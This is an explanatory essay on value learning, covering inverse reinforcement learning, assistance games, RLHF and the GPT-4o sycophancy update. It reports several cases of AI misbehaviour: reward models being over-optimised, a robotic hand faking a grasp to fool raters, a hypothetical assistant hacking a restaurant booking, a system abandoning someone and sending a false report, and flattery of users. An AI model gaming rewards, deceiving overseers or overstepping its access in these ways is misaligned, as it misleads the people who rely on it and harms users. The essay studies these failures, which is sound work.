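A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite, in which the reward is negated and the planner negates it again before planning. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. The perverse cake-eater is one example of this general problem.

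The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which basic operations like negation are short. They conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and give supporting arguments but no proof. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of every effect like this. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. I find the conjecture plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the mirror image is as simple as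 the original.

The result also applies to asking people what they want, since speech is behaviour. Saying "I like cake" is evidence of liking cake only if we assume that people mostly know what they like and say so. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must already share many of them, because people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Their theorem does not rule out value learning, but it shows that some of the knowledge required must come from a source other than observation and a preference for simple explanations.

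### Christiano's lookup table

Christiano had posed much the same difficulty in a thought experiment he called the easy goal inference problem. As in Shah's account of ambitious value learning, computing power and data are unlimited. The data are a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and the task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought the problem was wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

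Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair" because a system needs it to do better than the people it learns from. Machine learning normally improves by predicting more accurately, but a perfect prediction of a doctor's decisions includes the bad ones she makes at the end of a night shift. A system that follows that prediction will be exactly as good as she is. To do better, it needs a model of her errors to identify which decisions to discard. More accurate prediction can't supply this, because the bad decisions are as much a part of the data as the good ones.

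He did not expect cognitive science to settle the matter either. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be "reproductive success", which nobody wants a machine to maximise for them. He thought enough progress would more likely show that the question is badly defined.

Christiano was otherwise enthusiastic about systems that infer what their users want. Researchers can build them now and check in each domain whether the ability to direct AI is keeping up with the ability to build it. In narrow domains people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is good enough, so the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but he doubted it could work for designing a city or running a company. One commenter suggested a system could default to preserving a person's agency wherever her preferences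 are unclear. This is close to narrow value learning, and it leaves part of the original task undone.

### Modelling the mistakes

One reply is to model people's mistakes explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 by Evans and colleagues, who used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with particular biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give far too much weight to immediate rewards. Consider someone who plans her walk home to avoid the bakery but buys cake whenever she passes it. A system that assumes her errors are random, and so should average out, will interpret the repeated purchases as a love of cake and struggle to explain the detours. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both the purchases and the detours, because it can infer that she would rather not eat cake but gives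 in when it is near.

This is a real improvement, and it works because the designers assumed that the detour expresses her values and the purchase is a lapse. Someone else might say that she enjoys cake and has a needlessly strict idea of health. The method also depends on having the right list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They see promise in a more flexible method, which starts with a planner that makes random errors and adjusts it to fit a person who errs systematically.

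Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thought the more basic problem was treating values as a utility function, which records what someone chooses but not why. In an experiment he cites, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their pointing would show a preference for fewer treats. Utility functions also can't represent an addict who wants a drug but wants not to want it, or the difference between wanting something and liking it, which depend on separate brain processes.

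A utility function also doesn't explain how people extend their values to something new. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and it made a new kind of travel possible. A system that had learned only "landowners control the air above their land" could not have inferred that the change would be acceptable.

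Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that generalise over situations in which a person has previously felt rewarded, and that they carry a positive or negative feeling which varies with context. A value learner could then use how people feel about things as well as what they choose. He gave liking more weight than wanting, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, but he called this an intuition that needed more investigation. The weighting is also a normative assumption, since a brain scan could not show that liking ought to count more.

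### Inferring values from other values

Even a perfect interpretation of everything a person has done would not reveal most of her values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that he would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had reason to show it. Statistics can fill some of these gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like a band she hasn't heard because many similar people have heard it. But there are no similar cases for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe, and the more an AI system can change the world, the more often it will face such outcomes.

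People manage this easily for strangers. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. Many values are instrumental, meaning that people hold them for the sake of something else, so a system that knows the more basic value and the person's beliefs can work out the rest. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

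$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what $o$ is worth for its own sake and $\text{Impact}(o, x_i)$ is the difference that $o$ makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$.

Take a woman who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Being vaccinated is worth nothing in itself, so

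$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = 0 + \big(0.02 \times (-100)\big) - \big(0.10 \times (-100)\big) = 8.$$

If she were already immune, the same formula would give 0. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. That inference would give no reason to expect that she also washes her hands in winter, or to stop offering vaccines to someone who doesn't need them.

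The argument is conceptual, and de Font-Reaulx reports no experiments. It seems strong for scorpions and catastrophes, which threaten things nearly everyone cares about. The airspace case is harder because the basic values conflict and somebody has to weigh them. The method also needs some correct values to start from, and those still have to be inferred from behaviour, with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

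De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that depend on false beliefs. If someone smokes only because she thinks it is harmless, should the system help her smoke? The same problem can arise in everyday requests. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. She sees the reservation and approves because she doesn't know how the assistant got it.

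### Assistance games

In all these methods the machine watches and the person behaves as if nobody were there. An assistance game makes her a participant. The off-switch game was a very small example, and the general form has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same surroundings and share one reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for her goal and which only she knows. Both players try to maximise

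$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The assistant can ask questions, wait, or start with the parts of the job that don't depend on the human's answer. It gains nothing by fooling her, because its score depends on her actual goal and not on her opinion of the result. The human can also choose actions that show what she wants, but the assistant still has to interpret what she does, so it needs a model of how her goals lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this model a planner, and the game doesn't supply it.

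For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of such games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in an environment modelled on Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the human has the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A correct change to a block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

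An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped. Because it didn't know the plan, it mostly placed blocks wrongly early in training and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which worked slightly better, but they warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building. The best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house.

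AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, then uses these predictions to plan. In tests with the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

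To simulate the human, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. The model closest to the noisy chooser was the worst at predicting what real people did, and it finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning towards the goal, and finished 44 per cent in five minutes. Even for a task as simple as stacking blocks, the researchers needed data about real people to get the error model roughly right.

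They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI products. One predicts what the human will do next, as autocomplete does. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In a separate study, real people built the same house alone and with different assistants, and rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale.

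| Assistant | Actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by the assistant | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single step left or right was good. The experiment shows that an assistant can work out one goal among an enormous number of possible goals while it helps. It is a much weaker test of the problem of mistaken values, since the participants had the plan in front of them and knew exactly what to build.

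### Tests with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a second model playing the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no training. The assistant lists several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then simulates possible answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement in its final action outweighs the user's trouble in replying. It therefore doesn't ask questions that would reduce its uncertainty without changing what it does.

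In a test of planning household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often acted without asking first. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Another language model simulated all the users, so nobody yet knows how well the gains carry over to people.

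Language models don't seem to be naturally good at such games. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on cooperative tasks in which each model held private information. The total amount of text was fixed, but the number of turns varied. The models often did no better in conversation than when one summarised what it knew and the other acted immediately. Humans did about as well with less text.

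### How much a cooperative human helps

A person who knows that the assistant is watching can make her goal easier to infer. If two first moves are equally good for building a tower, but only one would also make sense for building a bridge, she can choose the other to show that she wants the tower. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which such a choice reveals the goal in a single step, provided that the assistant expects her to teach. Standard methods that assume she is only doing the task can improve only up to a point, because they treat the two moves as equivalent. The paper checks this on a simple block-building example.

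*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which a human and an assistant must learn to cooperate. In each round, the human sees her current preference, but the assistant sees only her action. The paper gives learning algorithms for both players that, over many rounds, earn on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

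These guarantees hold under two conditions that value learning may not meet. The assistant observes the true reward after every round, but in most of the cases above nobody can observe it. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would with an assistant that changes what its user wants.

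## Learning values from labelled examples and human feedback

People label examples by marking cases as good or bad, or by saying which of two is better, and a system learns to extend their judgements to new cases. Labelling is a form of behaviour, so this method, like any other that infers values from behaviour, needs an account of people's mistakes. It seems more direct, but it still assumes that people mostly label things according to what they value. This assumption has sometimes failed in commercial products.

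### Rating outcomes instead of pictures

Soares called the method inductive value learning. A value learner of this kind would learn from outcomes labelled with ratings, much as a cat classifier learns from labelled pictures, and would then rate new outcomes itself.

A picture can be represented as a grid of pixels however good the classifier becomes, but it is much less clear what an outcome is or how to record one in a data set. Labelling the system's sensor readings is not enough. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a system that should put lunch in a room. Its trainers place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good. If the system can make a fake sandwich that weighs the same as a real one and looks real to the camera and the person in the room, the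 training data can't distinguish the fake from lunch. Better sensors make the fake harder to produce, but a very capable system might still manage it. The labels therefore have to refer to things in the world, which requires finding those things in the system's model of the world.

### Finding diamonds after a change in physics

That model may change as the system learns. Soares gives the example of programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They think of matter as made of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system arrives at a better theory, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool then finds no atoms in the model and reports that no outcome contains diamond.

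The system keeps working at this point. Suppose it assigns the new theory a probability of 99.9 per cent and the old one 0.1 per cent. One plan would make a tonne of diamond if the new theory is true and nothing otherwise. Another would make one gram, only if the old theory is true. The first plan scores zero because the tool can't identify diamond in the new theory, and the second scores slightly more than zero. The system therefore chooses the second plan and bases all its actions on a theory to which it assigns almost no probability.

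A chemist would recognise that a nucleus with six protons belongs to what the old theory called a carbon atom. Soares wanted a system that could make the same connection, and called the problem ontology identification, an ontology being a list of what exists. He suggested that the system could use its ordinary methods for inferring causes to work out what the labels describe, and repeat this whenever its world model improved. He thought formalising this would need new ideas, including a better understanding of models with several levels of description, since people rarely think about what they value at the level of atoms. Diamond is also an unusually easy case because the old theory defines it exactly, while no theory offers a comparable definition of a person whose life is going well.

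### What the examples leave out

Even with a fixed world model, the examples may fit a rule that nobody intended. Soares retells an old story about a program trained to detect tanks hidden among trees. The photographs of empty woods were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy day. The program did very well on photographs held back from the same set but badly on new ones, because it had learned to measure brightness. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the program distinguishes American tanks from Soviet ones. Because the details vary, the story is better treated as a parable than as a record. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. Researchers there prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days, and a classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

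Soares called the equivalent mistake in value learning an unforeseen induction. Suppose the trainers give high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to those of pointless suffering. The simplest rule that fits the ratings may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A system with this rule might fill the world with machines that imitate happy people. Hibbard's proposal would have had the same result.

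He describes the mistake in terms of three quantities: how many human-shaped things appear happy, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, such things are about two metres tall and matter a great deal. The examples never separate the three quantities, so the labels can't show which one counts. But the number of happy-looking figures can be maximized only by making them very small, with few resources each, and such figures hardly matter morally.

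Adding one smiling doll labelled "worthless" to the training examples might correct the rule, even though adding ten thousand more happy people would not. The trainers probably won't include the doll, because they would think its label too obvious to need stating. Testing is unlikely to catch the mistake either, since people who overlook a dimension when choosing training examples tend to overlook it again when choosing tests.

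### Knowing which questions to ask

The trainers might not think of the doll, but perhaps the system can. Soares wanted it to notice which dimensions its examples leave open and ask about them, which he called ambiguity identification. But examples leave almost everything open. He imagined a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether happy-looking figures need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

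Taylor and colleagues turned to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and looks for a case on which these rules disagree. In their version of the tank story, all the American tanks appear on cloudy days and all the Soviet ones on sunny days, so the rules "American" and "dark picture" fit the labels equally well. The learner requests a label for a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and that one label eliminates one of the two rules.

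A stricter method is KWIK learning, short for "Knows What It Knows". A KWIK learner gives an answer only when all the rules that still fit its examples agree, and otherwise flags the case for a person to decide. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. MIRI wanted this kind of guarantee because a single mistake by a very capable system might be a catastrophe. Conformal prediction, an alternative, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues rejected it because the other 5 per cent could be disastrous.

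In 2016, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple families of rules, such as a small finite list. KWIK also requires one of the rules to be correct. If a system's list includes both "happy people" and "things that look like happy people", it will ask about the doll because the two rules classify it differently. If the list includes only the second rule, the system will confidently build dolls. A version of KWIK that tolerates a list with no correct rule may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

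Most methods also assume that new cases resemble the training examples. Using a detector may change the cases it has to classify, for example if an army starts disguising its tanks or spammers reword their messages to avoid a filter. A powerful value learner would change its surroundings far more than a spam filter does.

### How human comparisons become a reward

Language model developers now routinely use a form of inductive value learning. They ask people to rate text, which is much easier to put in a data set than outcomes are. The labels are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one consistently.

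*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model, rather than the contractors, rated the answers.

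The reward model turns comparisons into scores through the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers. This is the noisy chooser again, with $\beta$ set to 1. If 70 per cent of raters prefer $A$, the gap between the scores should be

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90 per cent preference gives about 2.2.

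Training finds these gaps by penalising the reward model each time a rater makes a choice. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the formula gave to that choice. Suppose again that 70 per cent prefer $A$. The average penalty is 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 0.61 for a gap of 0.85. It rises to 0.73 for an exaggerated gap of 2, because the penalty is then large each time a rater chooses $B$. The average is lowest at 0.85, so with enough comparisons the training converges on that gap.

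The formula can't show why people disagreed. A gap of 0.85 may mean that every rater slightly prefers $A$ but sometimes picks $B$ by mistake, or that seven raters in ten firmly want $A$ and the other three firmly want $B$. A helpful system would treat these two cases differently.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns InstructGPT to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. In a preliminary test, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. This suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of the 40 original contractors, though it is weak evidence about groups with quite different views.

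### Training against the reward model

The reward model has seen only answers like those the main model gave before the reinforcement learning began. For very different answers, its scores are guesses. Developers therefore usually reduce the reward when the main model drifts from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $y$ is an answer from $\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much more likely $\pi$ is than $\pi_0$ to give the answers $\pi$ produces, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over those answers. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

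*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the exact solution to a problem of this form. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two answers, $A$ and $B$, equally often, and the reward for $A$ is higher by about 0.85. If $\lambda = 1$, the trained model gives $A$ 70 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds in favour of $A$ rise to about 4,800 to 1, so users almost never see the answer that 30 per cent of raters preferred.

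Some developers do without the separate reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes direct preference optimisation, which rewrites the same objective so that the main model learns directly from the pairs. The survey calls this method much easier to implement and says it has become a standard alternative for models with public weights.

Both methods largely avoid ontology identification because the labels are attached to texts. A developer who moves to a new underlying model can fit a new reward model to the old comparisons, since they still apply to the same texts. That is roughly what Soares wanted when he proposed reinterpreting the labels each time the world model improved. However, the reward no longer refers to outcomes. A rater who compares two pieces of medical advice judges the advice without finding out whether the patient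 recovered. The training also shapes only what a model writes or does, which doesn't establish whether the model holds the values it expresses.

### Written principles

Examples can't cover everything, so developers also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developers train it on the results. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes that this takes less human labelling but makes the final behaviour depend on the quality of the principles.

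In 2025, OpenAI trained its models using both human ratings and the principles in its published Model Spec. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training combined several reward signals, which measured whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users. The developers chose the weight of each signal. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes user ratings as a way of teaching models how to apply the principles.

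Principles are a partial remedy for unforeseen inductions. One sentence can rule out smiling dolls without any examples of dolls, and a general principle may cover cases that its writers never imagined. The model must interpret the words as intended, which is much more realistic for a language model than for the systems Soares had in mind. Even a correct interpretation does not ensure that the principle will outweigh the other signals in training.

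### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters' judgement, and a model trained hard enough against it will exploit the imperfections. Measuring this with people would be expensive because it takes a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

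The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured how far the optimised model had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they optimised by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

With reinforcement learning, it followed $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they turn into losses. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one for noisy choices.)

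With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, because the extra search finds answers that the small reward model overrates.

Gao and colleagues based their formula for choosing among $n$ answers on data with $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The penalty for drift did not raise the best gold score available at a given distance from the starting model. It had much the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

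They attributed the shortfall to more than one cause, including ordinary noise. If a reward model's score is the true score plus an independent error of equal variance, choosing an answer that scores 2 points above average gains only 1 point of true score on average. Noise this simple fits none of Soares's three problems, since no dimension is missing and there is no ambiguity to ask about. It also can't explain the fall, because a higher score still means a better answer on average.

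The fall looks like an unforeseen induction, similar to the tank detector's reliance on brightness. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good in itself. Optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen models give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

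Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits models trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting the objective for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the misleading features.

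It helps more to collect fresh labels during training. Developers can stop several times, collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers and fit a new reward model, so that raters see the strange answers that optimisation has found. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into $k$ stages should raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, under simplifying assumptions that they had not tested. Repeated labelling is a crude substitute for ambiguity identification, because people label the poorly covered cases that training reaches, but the system does not identify those cases itself.

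### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the results but could not give a clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$ from the starting model, the expected gain in true reward is at most about

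$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}},$$

leaving out an adjustment for how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $M$ random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as $M$ grows, and learning from comparisons has the same limit. The formula also shows how far to let the model drift. A divergence well below $\log M$ wastes some of the data, and one well above it risks over-optimisation.

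They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, recording the highest gold reward reached for each amount of data. For reward models of 0.6 billion parameters, their favoured curve, based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57 per cent. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The pattern also held when noise made about a third of the gold model's labels differ from its true preference.

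The gain grows so slowly that raising it substantially takes far more comparisons. If it is strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000 to the fourth power, or a trillion.

The study is limited evidence about real products because the rater was another model and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. It does not cover a system that asks well-chosen questions, so the result strengthens the case for ambiguity identification. Statisticians have begun to work on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites papers from the same year on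 active learning and on uncertainty in learning preferences.

### When the raters are wrong

In all these experiments, the labels are right, at least on average. Gao and colleagues point out that real raters may choose answers that only appear to give them what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and raters watching through a camera approved.

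Soares had also foreseen this difficulty, though he did not list it among the problems of learning from labels. He imagined an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option. Taylor and colleagues add that a rater who is cleverer than the system may still be fooled, because some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. If a system writes novels, for example, rewording an obscure book may be much easier than detecting the plagiarism. They discuss training the system to submit, with each novel, a report listing the works it drew on, but nobody knew what such reports should contain in general.

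The best-known commercial case was a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model praised people excessively and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

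OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail in a longer post a few days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that tests the changes separately, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy was due to the new signal.

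This resembles an unforeseen induction, since a thumbs-up may mean that an answer helped or that it pleased, and the two often go together. But a person would mark a smiling doll as worthless, whereas a user may well prefer a flattering answer. More ratings of the same kind would reinforce the error, and a system that detected the ambiguity and asked the user would get the same judgment. The failure therefore does not fully fit any of Soares's three problems. Correcting it requires an account of how raters go wrong, which Christiano said any system needs in order to do better than the people it learns from.

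OpenAI's tests missed the problem for much the same reason Soares gave in 2015. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company tried the update on a small number of users but judged the trial partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence used in the reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

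The model was sycophantic even though the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. After the withdrawal, the company started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

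## Whether language models have already learned human values

Current language models usually do what their users mean, even when a request is vague or badly worded. Some researchers conclude that these models have largely solved the problem that value learning was meant to address. Others reply that knowing what people value was never the hard part, and that the models may not act on this knowledge when it matters.

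### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment. He distinguished three achievements:

- An AI system understands human values somewhere in its workings.
- People have an explicit function that they can consult about the value of any outcome.
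- An AI system cares about maximising that function.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that a very capable system would understand human values, and that it had always expected further difficulty in making the system care about them. His claim was about having an explicit value function, which requires more than a system that understands human values, since such a system might lie or stay silent when people ask about them. GPT-4 answers moral questions openly, and Barnett judged its answers to be nearly as good as an average person's. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its replies as a value function about as good as a human.

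Barnett tested this against an essay by Yudkowsky in which a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. The man also wants her alive and unburned, and a complete wish would have to include every such judgement he would make. GPT-4 supplies most of these judgements without being asked for them. Barnett thought it unfair to reply that an AI needs better-than-human moral judgement, because in Yudkowsky's essay an ordinary human brain already contains everything the wish needs.

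Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), when it would be too late to use that ability for alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such good language skills so early. Restating his main point a year later, Barnett wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong imagined a system that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas current models generally follow instructions as the user intended.

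### Why caring might be harder than knowing

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and that shaping preferences is much harder than improving predictions.

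One reader summarised Barnett's case as a very short program that asks GPT what is good. If designers only have to build in those few lines, the complexity of human values is no longer much of an obstacle. A defender of MIRI's position replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system's own reasoning and follow every step of it.

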